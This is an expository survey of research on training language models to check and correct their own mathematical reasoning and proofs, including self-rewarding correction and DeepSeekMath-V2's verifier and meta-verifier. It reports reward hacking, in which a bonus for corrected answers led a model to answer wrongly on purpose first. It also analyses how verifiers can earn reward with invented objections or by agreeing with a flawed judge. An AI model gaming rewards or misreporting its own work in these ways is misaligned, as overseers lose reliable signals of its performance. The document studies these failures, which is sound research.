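Earlier researchers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang, Chen and colleagues found that those experiments had used the known answer to decide when to stop. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 97.5%. The rule prevents the model from revising right solutions and gives it extra attempts at the problems it got wrong.

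Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and the changes it did make lowered its accuracy overall. The researchers conclude that the models couldn't tell whether their reasoning was correct. They also suspect that asking a model to review its answer biases it towards changing that answer. After one round of review, Llama 2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on which of three review prompts it received, compared with 62.0% before review.

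Correction also takes extra model calls, which could instead generate more answers for a majority vote. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers, accuracy after nine responses was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and repairing them separately. The models generally had trouble finding mistakes, even clear-cut ones. When the researchers supplied the true location and had the model start again from there, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. Repair was therefore not the main obstacle, although a correct location also tells the model that there is a mistake to fix, which makes it much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have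 difficulty locating errors in students' solutions even when given a correct reference solution.

Training taught a model to correct its own errors, which prompting had not done. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model over two successive attempts at each problem, with a reward designed for self-correction. On MATH problems, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than its first. Most of the improvement from training came from keeping answers that were already right. The rate at which the model changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

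### What has changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, often checking and revising their work. DeepSeek's researchers saw this behaviour emerge during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, doubt that the reward alone explains it. They found that Qwen2.5-Math models already corrected themselves occasionally before such training, and that plain reinforcement learning didn't reliably make them do it more. Similar training had also improved Llama models less in mathematics. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models that benefited had seen examples of self-correction earlier in their training.

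Reasoning models are also better at finding errors, as o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o on ProcessBench showed.

Prompting such a model to check its finished answer seems to have little effect on accuracy. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ScRPO* with two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 58.8% to 59.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and stayed at 74.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the models had already made whatever corrections they could while writing their answers.

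The 2023 conclusion is probably out of date for the strongest models. In the small olympiad experiment described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro improved its proofs without outside feedback by revising them until they passed its own checks. This took many structured checks of each proof rather than a single request to look again, and the problems were hard enough to leave many errors to repair.

### Self-rewarding correction

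Xiong, Zhang and colleagues trained a single model to solve a problem, evaluate its answer and revise it if necessary. The evaluation may contain reasoning, but must end with a fixed phrase that marks the answer as correct or wrong. If the model marks the answer as correct, it stops. Otherwise it writes a new solution and evaluates that too.

Untrained models almost never produce this whole sequence unprompted, so the researchers could not simply generate many outputs and keep the good ones. They used *sequential rejection sampling*, which generates each part separately, filters it and joins the parts together:

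1. The model writes 50 solutions to each problem. A program sorts them into right and wrong using the known answer.
2. The model evaluates each solution eight times. The program keeps one evaluation whose verdict matches the known answer.
3. The researchers tell the model that its solution was wrong, and it writes a revision. They do this eight times for each wrong solution. They also do it four times for each right solution, to collect cases where the model withstands a false alarm.
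4. The program joins the parts into one text and keeps three kinds of sequence.

| First solution | Verdict | Revision | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The verdict and the revision |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Only the revision |
| Right | Correct | None | The verdict and, in practice, the first solution |

In the second kind of training example, the verdict is mistaken, so the model sees it only as context and isn't trained to produce it. The model learns to arrive at the right answer again. In the third kind, the researchers also trained the model on the first solution, because training only on verdicts and revisions had slightly worsened its first attempts.

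One example problem is to count the three-letter words, made from the letters A to E with repeats allowed, that contain both A and B. The model first answers 38. When it evaluates this answer, it calculates that 101 of the 125 possible words lack A or B, which leaves 24, and marks 38 as wrong. It then repeats the calculation in its revision and gives 24. In this case, the model notices the error by solving the problem a second time and never establishes where the first solution went wrong.

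Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B took about 32,000 such sequences, roughly half of them with a wrong first solution. Reinforcement learning came next. It maximises the following quantity, averaged over problems and outputs:

u − η × D

Here u is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, D measures how far the model has moved from the fine-tuned version, and η sets the strength of the penalty for that distance. The researchers tried both a multi-turn version of DPO, which learns from pairs, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns directly from the reward.

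The name "self-rewarding" can mislead here, because the model judges whole answers rather than single steps, and its verdict is never used as a training reward. Training instead relies on known answers to sort the solutions, select the evaluations and determine u. The model uses its own judgement only while answering, to decide whether to stop or revise. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues state this explicitly and contrast their method with the original self-rewarding loop.

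### What it gained

The results on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, are as follows. "Repaired" and "spoiled" are percentages of all problems.

| Method | First attempt | Final | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to correct | 65.4% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Untrained, told which answers are wrong | 65.4% | 66.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned on successful revisions, no verdict | 71.6% | 70.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
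| Self-rewarding, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 77.2% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Self-rewarding, with DPO | 72.8% | 78.6% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Self-rewarding, with PPO | 75.8% | 80.2% | 4.8% | 0.4% |

Prompting the untrained model to correct itself lowered its score by 14 points. Even when the researchers told it which answers were wrong, it corrected only 4% of them. This doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who also told their models where the mistake was.

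The models in the third and fourth rows both corrected a wrong answer on 5.0% of problems. The model without a verdict revised every answer and made a correct one wrong on 6.2% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the model with a verdict. The verdict prevented most of these errors by signalling when to stop revising.

The comparison with models that answer only once is less favorable. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues trained three such models from the same base model, using its own solutions and known answers.

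| Training | MATH500, single / corrected | OlympiadBench, single / corrected | Minerva Math, single / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.0% / 77.2% | 40.1% / 39.4% | 32.0% / 28.7% |
| DPO | 76.8% / 78.6% | 39.0% / 40.1% | 31.6% / 34.6% |
| PPO | 79.4% / 80.2% | 39.5% / 43.4% | 33.1% / 38.4% |

On MATH500, the self-rewarding model solved one more problem out of 500 than its single-attempt counterpart after fine-tuning, and four more with PPO. Learning to correct had made first attempts less accurate (72.6% instead of 77.0% after fine-tuning), and most of the apparent gain from correction only made up for this. On the other two sets, the self-rewarding model scored lower than its counterpart after fine-tuning alone. With PPO it led by 3.9 and 5.3 points, which is better evidence for the method, though 1.5 and 0.9 of those points came from better first attempts. The self-rewarding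 models also write more text per problem, and this table doesn't adjust for that.

### Where the errors go

On MATH500, the fine-tuned model recognised 93.0% of right answers but only 47.7% of wrong ones. Combining these rates with its first-attempt accuracy of 72.6% gives a breakdown of outcomes for all the problems, which is approximate because the rates exclude the small share of outputs without a usable evaluation.

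| First answer and verdict | Share of all problems | Effect of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right, approved | 67.5% | None |
| Right, flagged as wrong | 5.1% | 0.4% spoiled |
| Wrong, flagged as wrong | 13.1% | 5.0% repaired |
| Wrong, approved | 14.3% | None |

The final accuracy is 72.6 + 5.0 − 0.4 = 77.2%. The model missed slightly more than half of its errors and corrected about 38% of those it caught. When it wrongly flagged a correct answer, it reached the right answer again more than nine times out of ten, so false alarms did little harm.

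On the same figures, the model would gain only 0.4 points of accuracy if it stopped changing correct answers to wrong ones. If it detected every wrong answer and still corrected 38% of them, its final accuracy would be about 83%. If it instead corrected every error it already detects, accuracy would be about 85%. The 83% estimate is probably too high, since the errors the model now misses may also be harder for it to correct.

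After reinforcement learning (PPO) on final correctness, the model still recognised only 47.6% of wrong answers, compared with 98.6% of right ones. On OlympiadBench, the share of wrong answers it recognised fell from 45.9% to 39.3%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from better first attempts, and after about 100 training steps the difference between first and final accuracy began to shrink. This makes sense because the reward is the same whether the model gets the answer right immediately or after a correction.

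The researchers then tried to encourage correction by raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 when a wrong first answer led to a right final one. The model learned to answer wrongly first. After 150 training steps, its first attempts on MATH500 were right 18.6% of the time and its final answers 77.6%. This was reward hacking, even though the reward was based entirely on known answers and not on a model's judgment.

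### The model's own verdict or a separate judge?

A separate reward model could supply the verdict instead. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues compared the two options in a simpler experiment with Llama-3 models, which gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. A fixed instruction then asked for either a revision or a confirmation. They trained the separate reward model on the same data as the self-rewarding model. These are the results on MATH.

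| Writer | Source of the verdict | First attempt | Final | Right answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Separate judge | 36.2% | 39.2% | 66.9% | 88.4% |
| Original model | Self-rewarding model | 36.2% | 38.9% | 67.0% | 86.7% |
| Self-rewarding model | Itself | 37.1% | 40.3% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Self-rewarding model | Known answers | 37.1% | 46.8% | 100% | 100% |

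The researchers say that the self-rewarding model does better than correction with a separate judge, based on final scores of 40.3% and 39.2%. But most of that lead came from the first attempts, and the improvements from first to final answer were nearly equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points. When both judges assessed answers from the same model, the separate judge did slightly better. The abstract's word, "comparable", is a fairer description. The practical advantage of self-reward is that only one model has to run.

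The self-rewarding model recognised 86.7% of the original model's wrong answers but only 76.4% of its own. The researchers attribute this gap to a mismatch in the training data: the model learned to judge solutions written by the original Llama, then began to write differently. The gap could also be an early sign that the model misses errors in its own text that it would catch elsewhere. If the model had judged every answer correctly, the gain would have been 9.7 points instead of 3.2.

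Training on a higher proportion of wrong first solutions made the model better at recognising wrong answers but worse at recognising right ones. With about twice as many wrong first solutions as right ones, it recognised 82.4% of wrong answers and 63.6% of right ones. With equal numbers, the rates were 75.3% and 72.1%. Adding 60,000 sequences in which the model wrongly rejects a right answer but still ends with the right answer reduced the chance that it would change a right answer to a wrong one after such a mistake from 45.0% to 36.1%.

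Training on a stronger model's revisions was less successful, as it can apparently make a model better at solving problems but worse at recognising when its answers are right. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the revisions, Llama-3-8B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 22.6% to 28.3%, but the gain from correction fell from 5.3 points to 2.2. The model recognised only 36.7% of its right answers, compared with 63.6% when it learned from its own revisions.

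The Llama results also illustrate the earlier formula. When an untrained Llama-3-8B was prompted to correct itself, its accuracy rose from 20.7% to 22.0% on MATH, where most first answers were wrong, but fell from 64.0% to 48.1% on GSM8K, where most were right.

### Correcting a step as soon as it is written

Waiting until the end lets an early mistake spread through the rest of the solution. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *S³C-Math*, taught models to interrupt themselves after a bad step, explain the mistake and write a corrected one. They needed training texts that contain such interruptions, and made them from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 worked solutions:

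1. They fine-tune Llama-3-8B on four fifths of the solutions and use it on the remaining fifth, so that it can't just repeat solutions it has memorised. They do this five times to cover the whole set.
2. The model reads the first few steps of a correct solution and writes several candidates for the next step.
3. It finishes the solution 16 times from each candidate. If no attempt reaches the known answer, the program labels the candidate wrong.
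4. The program inserts the wrong step into the original solution, followed by an admission of the mistake and the original correct step.
5. The larger Llama-3-70B receives both versions of the step and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and how to fix it.

Fine-tuning leaves the wrong step out of the loss, so the model learns to react to the mistake without learning to make it. The method uses no reinforcement learning and therefore no reward. The outside information comes from the known answers, the worked solutions and the larger model. Like other methods that use rollouts, the labelling wrongly counts a false step as correct if it still leads to the right answer.

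A model can correct an error even when its explanation for the correction is wrong. In one test problem, a puppy eats one cup of dog food a day for 180 days and two cups a day after that, and the model must work out how many 110-cup bags the puppy needs in its first year. The trained model first multiplies two cups by 365 days. It then recalculates using two cups a day for only the remaining 185 days, and reaches the correct total of 550 cups, or five bags. Its explanation is muddled, however, because it proposes using a variable for the length of the puppy's life, which the problem doesn't need.

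The gains were modest. Llama-3-8B improved from 81.1% to 82.9% on GSM8K and from 30.6% to 33.1% on MATH. The stronger Qwen2-Math-72B gained 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH. Adding more of the original solutions to the same problems, without corrections, didn't raise GSM8K accuracy and added only 0.3 points on MATH, so the corrections probably caused most of the smaller model's improvement.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether correcting single steps is better than correcting whole solutions. They built a second dataset of the same size in which the correction comes only after a complete wrong solution. Neither dataset in this comparison included the written reflections.

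| Training data for Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 81.1% | 30.6% |
| With whole-solution correction | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| With step correction | 81.7% | 32.3% |

Step correction led by 1.7 points on GSM8K, or about 22 problems, and by 0.1 points on MATH. This weak advantage comes from a single training run and appears mainly on the easier problems, where solutions are shorter and an early error affects fewer later steps. The researchers report final accuracy but not how often the models caught their errors or interrupted a sound step, so the results can't be analyzed in the same way as those for self-rewarding correction. Some of the gain could come from better first attempts at each step.

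### Training solving and checking together

Methods described as self-correcting differ in what judges the corrections. In *Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models*, by Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi (2025), a model revises its failed solutions, but a separate process reward model and an outcome reward model score the revisions. During reinforcement learning, the next three methods use a program rather than a model to compare final answers with known ones and derive every reward from the result.

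Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, have the model alternate between attempts and checks until a check approves the latest attempt. They first fine-tune it on about 3,000 to 4,600 sequences built from its own failed attempts, each followed by a check that finds the failure, and ending with a right solution. Existing language models write these checks, and a model acting as a judge filters out the invalid ones. Harder problems get longer sequences, with up to four attempts. Reinforcement learning follows, in two versions:

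- The outcome version gives a reward of 1 if the last attempt is right and −1 if not.
- The process version rewards every attempt and every check separately. An attempt earns 1 if its answer is right, and a check earns 1 if its verdict agrees with the known answer. Otherwise each gets −1.

"Process" here refers to whole attempts and whole checks, not to reasoning steps. The process version improved the accuracy of the checks more, but the outcome version gave equal or better final accuracy. Averaged over seven problem sets, the process version scored 62.0% and the outcome version 62.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 38.2% and 40.3%.

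Ma and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 51.0% to 81.6% by fine-tuning it on 3,111 sequences. Much of that gain probably comes from learning to answer in the expected way. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues got 65.4% from the same model without fine-tuning it, and Ma and colleagues reached 80.2% by fine-tuning it on an equal amount of ordinary reasoning from another model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.1 points on average from the fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model to 84.4%, compared with 82.4% for a published model trained from the same base only to give correct answers.

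Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for a model to check an answer. It can solve the problem again and compare the results, or it can test the answer another way, such as by putting it back into the equation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving the problem again approved 91.2% of right first answers and caught 56.7% of wrong ones. Other tests approved 82.8% of right answers and caught 68.0% of wrong ones. The researchers chose the second method because it is less biased towards approval.

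Whether that is the better choice depends on how well the model handles false alarms. If 80% of first answers are right, other tests catch errors on 2.3% more problems but raise false alarms on about 6.7% more. Their overall accuracy, which includes checks of later attempts, is 61.6%, lower than either rate for first answers. The checks must therefore get much less reliable after a failed attempt, when the remaining problems are presumably harder.

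RISE, the method introduced in *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to solve problems and check solutions in the same batch. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program scores them against the known answer. The model then critiques some of these solutions and predicts their scores. It earns the full reward if its prediction matches the program's score. Because the program's scores also serve as labels for checking, no separate labels are needed.

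The table compares RISE with the same reinforcement learning without the checking task, using Qwen2.5 models and averaging over five problem sets. The last column, calculated from RISE's solving accuracy, shows roughly what a model would score by rejecting every solution.

| Model size | Solving, without / with checking task | Correct verdicts, without / with checking task | Rejecting everything |
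|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% / 24.4% | 26.8% / 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% / 33.5% | 35.8% / 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% / 42.9% | 46.6% / 69.2% | 57.1% |

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of checking when most solutions are wrong, so the apparently enormous improvement may be misleading. The smallest model's verdicts were no more accurate on average than rejecting every solution. Without the checking task, the models were only slightly more accurate than if they had approved everything. The improvement is clearer on the MATH problems, where right and wrong solutions are more evenly balanced. The smallest model judged 75.9% of its solutions to these problems correctly, whereas approving all of them would have scored about 55%.

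The effect on solving was much smaller, at 0.4 to 1.2 points. Weighting a vote over four answers by the model's own verdicts added 0.2 points for the middle model and 1.9 for the largest. Liu and colleagues also took the solutions to be checked from an already trained model instead of the one in training. Solving stayed about the same, but checking got much worse, which suggests that to learn checking, a model has to train on the errors it currently makes.

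An example from the RISE paper shows how a model can carry out a check correctly and still accept a wrong answer. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. A model trained without the checking task answers 222, then verifies that 222 is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. These correct checks show only that 222 is a multiple of 6. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, which together show that it is a multiple of 30.

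Li and colleagues' ScRPO trains a model to analyze its errors without requiring it to notice them first. During ordinary GRPO training, the program collects wrong solutions to problems that the model solves between a third and two thirds of the time. Every five rounds, it returns some of these to the model, labeled as wrong. The model writes an analysis of the mistake and then a corrected solution. The reward is 1 if the corrected answer matches the known one, but the program uses it to train the model only on the analysis. The aim is to reinforce diagnoses that lead to successful corrections, rather than the particular solutions that follow them.

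During training, the share of errors that the model could repair rose from 8.4% to as much as 19.0% for the smaller of the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the larger. The smaller model's average accuracy on test problems was 64.8% and the larger's was 77.8%, compared with 62.5% and 76.4% for GRPO alone. Much of this lead came from the rule that selects problems of medium difficulty. Without it, the scores fell by 1.1 and 1.2 points, leaving the larger model only 0.2 points ahead of GRPO.

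## Training a model to grade its own proofs

Most of the self-correction methods relied on known final answers, but a proof has no such answer to check. If the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the question already states the conclusion. An invalid proof can end with the same statement, so the judge has to assess the reasoning.

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which expresses every inference as code. But most mathematics is written in ordinary prose, and training a model on final answers doesn't teach it to judge prose proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way often approve proofs with obvious flaws.

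A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes a proof, lists the proof's problems and scores it. DeepSeek's researchers first train a verifier, then use it to train a proof writer, and repeat the cycle.

### Training the verifier

The first verifier learned from human grades.

1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics.
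2. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs. Its first drafts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them several times.
3. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
4. Reinforcement learning trained a model to read a proof, describe any issues and give a score. If the expert's score is s and the model's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided that the output has the required format.

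Shao and colleagues don't say how many proofs the experts scored or how often the experts agreed with one another.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn it with a false explanation. The earlier proof about n² + n deserves 0 because it covers only even n. A verifier that gives it 0 because "the square of an even number may be odd" still gets the full reward, even though that objection is false.

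### Penalising invented issues

The researchers' solution is *meta-verification*, a second check of whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Experts graded some of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on these grades. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade. For the n² + n proof, the rewards might be as follows.

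| Verifier's response | Closeness to the true score | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, odd n is missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, invented error in line 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 0.5, odd n is a minor omission | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score 1, no issues | 0 | Any | 0 |

The reward doesn't require the verifier to list every error. If a proof has two fatal flaws, a verifier that finds only one and scores the proof 0 can still earn the full reward.

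The researchers trained the new verifier on both kinds of expert grades, so a single model could verify proofs and check analyses. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of its analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. But training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the ratings would probably have risen even if the analyses had become more convincing without becoming more accurate. New expert grades would have been better evidence that the analyses had improved.

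### Rewarding an honest self-evaluation

The writer starts as a copy of the verifier, and reinforcement learning rewards it for proofs that the verifier scores highly. But Shao and colleagues found that when they asked the trained writer to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore made the self-evaluation part of the task. The writer must follow each proof with an analysis and a score, using the same criteria as the verifier. Its reward is

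R = F × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m)

- F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if not.
- s is the verifier's score for the proof.
- s′ is the writer's score for its own proof.
- m is the meta-verification grade for the writer's analysis.

Suppose the writer produces the flawed proof about n² + n, and the verifier scores it 0. If the writer's self-evaluation identifies the missing case of odd n and also scores the proof 0, the proof earns nothing but the evaluation earns full marks, so R = 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the self-evaluation instead calls the proof correct and scores it 1, the score-agreement term is 1 − |1 − 0| = 0, so the whole reward is 0. Reporting the error earns a higher reward because the writer's score then matches the verifier's.

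The table adds other cases. It assumes that m is 1 whenever the two scores match.

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A model that writes a bad proof and admits it earns less reward than one that writes a correct proof, even if the model wrongly rejects the correct proof, which still earns 0.76. The reward therefore avoids the problem described in the previous section, where a bonus for corrected answers led a model to answer wrongly on purpose. The self-evaluation term should also help on problems that are too hard for the model. GRPO needs rewards that differ between attempts, and the self-evaluations can still earn different rewards when every proof fails.

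However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. If the verifier misses the flaw and gives the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw earns 0.76, while one that denies it earns 1.00. The formula also doesn't reward caution. If the writer estimates a 60% chance that its proof is perfect and a 40% chance that it is worthless, its average reward, leaving m aside, is highest when it claims a perfect score.

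### Labelling new proofs without people

As the writer improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. The researchers first showed human graders several of the verifier's analyses of each proof to speed up their work. Later they automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports an issue, the program runs m meta-verifications of it. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
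3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine issue, the label is 1. The program discards the remaining unclear cases or sends them to experts.

Like the pessimistic verification described earlier, this procedure lets a few objections outweigh many approvals, but only after a second check confirms them.

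Suppose the verifier detects a certain flaw in 30% of its readings. If the readings are independent, at least one of eight will detect it 94% of the time, and at least two will do so 74% of the time. Training on the resulting labels can then teach the verifier to detect such flaws in one reading. The verifier can keep catching the writer's mistakes as the writer improves because it can read each proof many times, and because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Each cycle also uses proofs from the latest writer, so the verifier trains on the kind of mistakes it currently misses.

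In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't give figures for that agreement or the values they used for n, m and k.

If the verifier never notices a flaw, however, the program labels the proof 1, and the next verifier learns to approve it. Even repeated checks can miss an error. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human graders reviewed 150 cases in which a different model had found no error in any of eight checks, and found a substantive error in 7.5% of them. The rate was 30.2% when one of the eight checks had objected, so even a single objection is worth taking seriously.

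### Results and who graded them

The evaluations of DeepSeekMath-V2 differ a lot in how much they rely on its own verifier.

| Test | Problems | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house problems, one attempt | 91 | Beat GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five topics | Its own verifier |
| Shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2024, repeated revision | 31 | Scores rose with more revisions | Its own verifier |
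| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | The researchers' experts |
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 solved, 83.3% of points | Unnamed mathematical experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of points | Unnamed mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 12 | 11 solved, 118 points out of 120 | Unnamed mathematical experts |

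For the revision test, the model started 32 attempts at each shortlist problem and revised each proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or had written eight versions. More revisions raised both the average score of the final proofs and the score of the proof the model rated best, which was well above the average. But the final score was a majority vote of 32 analyses by the verifier, and the model had been trained to agree with the verifier. The test therefore shows that the model can revise a proof to meet the verifier's standards, but not whether those standards are right.

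The competition results are better evidence because people graded them, but they took far more computation. The model began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses and wrote a revision for every pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every revision also got 64 checks, a full run would take about half a million checks per problem.

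The model's IMO 2025 score was exactly at the gold-medal line, and its Putnam score was well above the best human score of 90. However, the official juries didn't grade the proofs, and Shao and colleagues don't say whether the graders knew that a model had written them. By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes model-written proofs submitted to the Miklós Schweitzer competition, whose official jury didn't know their origin. The Putnam and Chinese problems were also about a year old when DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included solutions.

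For every fully solved problem, the model's proof passed all 64 of its own checks. For the others, the model usually identified the real issues in its proof. These results suggest that its self-grades are meaningful, but they cover only 24 competition problems. Shao and colleagues didn't train a version without the self-evaluation reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributed.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) regraded DeepSeekMath-V2's ProofBench proofs with another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale. On the advanced half of the benchmark, the average of 64 gradings was 73.8%, about 12 points above the experts' score. The score fell to 57.7% when the researchers gave a proof 0 if any grading did. They adopted this rule because it brought the result closer to the experts' score, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The 73.8% is more informative because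 it shows how far averaged grades can exceed experts' grades on hard proofs.

That generosity may have little to do with favouring related models. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared model grades with human grades for university-level proofs. Claude models showed no significant preference for proofs by other Claude models. Gemini models slightly favoured proofs from their own family, but the effect was small compared with the judges' general tendency to grade too high.

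### Between judging steps and judging the whole

DeepSeek's verifier is prompted to go through the key or doubtful steps, explain whether each is right, and then give one score for the whole proof rather than scoring each step. The writer learns from this score as it would in whole-answer grading, so a low score still counts against the sound steps as well as the bad one.

Meta-verification and the writer also use the local comments, the first to check whether they are true and the second to decide what to revise. The verifier doesn't have to assign every flaw to a numbered line, so it can report a missing case that isn't part of any one step.

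*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that is closer to step-level judgement. It labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. The labels determine 70% of its reward and the verdict determines 30%. For a flawed proof, the reward for the labels is the share of good steps it accepts multiplied by the share of bad steps it rejects, so a verifier that approves every step gets zero for its labels.

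### What later models kept

Several groups built on DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2026. They mostly reused its judge or trained models on its outputs, and did not reward a model for grading itself accurately.

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) criticise the original method as expensive, hard to reproduce and dependent on human judgement at several stages. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. They then trained it with grades from a separate model, which followed a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The fine-tuned model scored 40% on ProofBench, or 57% when it could use up to two million tokens per problem.

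Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge for a 30-billion-parameter model called SU-01. The judge gave each proof a reward of 1 or 0. They also turned failed proofs into new training tasks, in which SU-01 had to criticise and repair its earlier attempt. This stage raised its score on the advanced half of ProofBench from 25.2% to 38.1%. Human experts gave SU-01 35 points out of 42 at IMO 2025 when it repeatedly checked and revised its work. A single attempt earned 21 under automatic grading, so some of the gap could come from the change of grader.

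Yang and colleagues trained another 30-billion-parameter model to write and verify proofs by having it imitate about 816,000 examples from V3.2-Speciale. It also scored 35 points on the IMO 2025 problems after checking and revising its solutions. One of the paper's co-authors, a former IMO gold medallist, graded five of the solutions, and a language model graded the sixth.

A strong enough model may not need special training to check proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that a pipeline of off-the-shelf models outscored the DeepSeekMath-V2 pipeline on the advanced half of ProofBench, and that its automatic grades agreed closely with those of blind human graders.

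In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a reward largely copied from DeepSeek's, but gave the proof score a weight of 1 and the self-evaluation a weight of 0. The model still improved from 162 to 180 points out of 210 on 30 olympiad-level problems, so a model can learn to write better proofs without a reward for self-evaluation. The researchers don't compare this version with one that keeps the self-evaluation reward, so that reward could still help.

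### Checking the self-grades

In that experiment, each model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs. It accepted a proof only if at least 60 of 64 checks gave a usable score and all the usable scores were perfect. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then marked the proofs out of 7. The third model in the table had learned proof writing, verification and meta-verification by imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

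| Model | Problems with a self-accepted proof | Jury's points for those proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Nemotron 3 Ultra | 23 | 145 out of 161 |
| Trained on proof scores | 23 | 152 out of 161 |
| Trained by imitation | 21 | 147 out of 147 |

Unanimous self-approval was thus a good sign that the jury would approve too, but strict checking also rejects many correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested the rule used in their competition system, in which both trained models had to approve a proof eight times. On 300 mostly difficult proofs, it accepted 1.1% of those that the jury considered flawed but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 of the 16 approvals would have rejected fewer correct proofs (59.4%) but accepted 17.0% of the flawed ones. False rejections do little harm in a search, because the model can revise a rejected proof or submit it if it finds nothing better.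 If the same rule supplied training rewards, most correct proofs in a set like this would count as failures.

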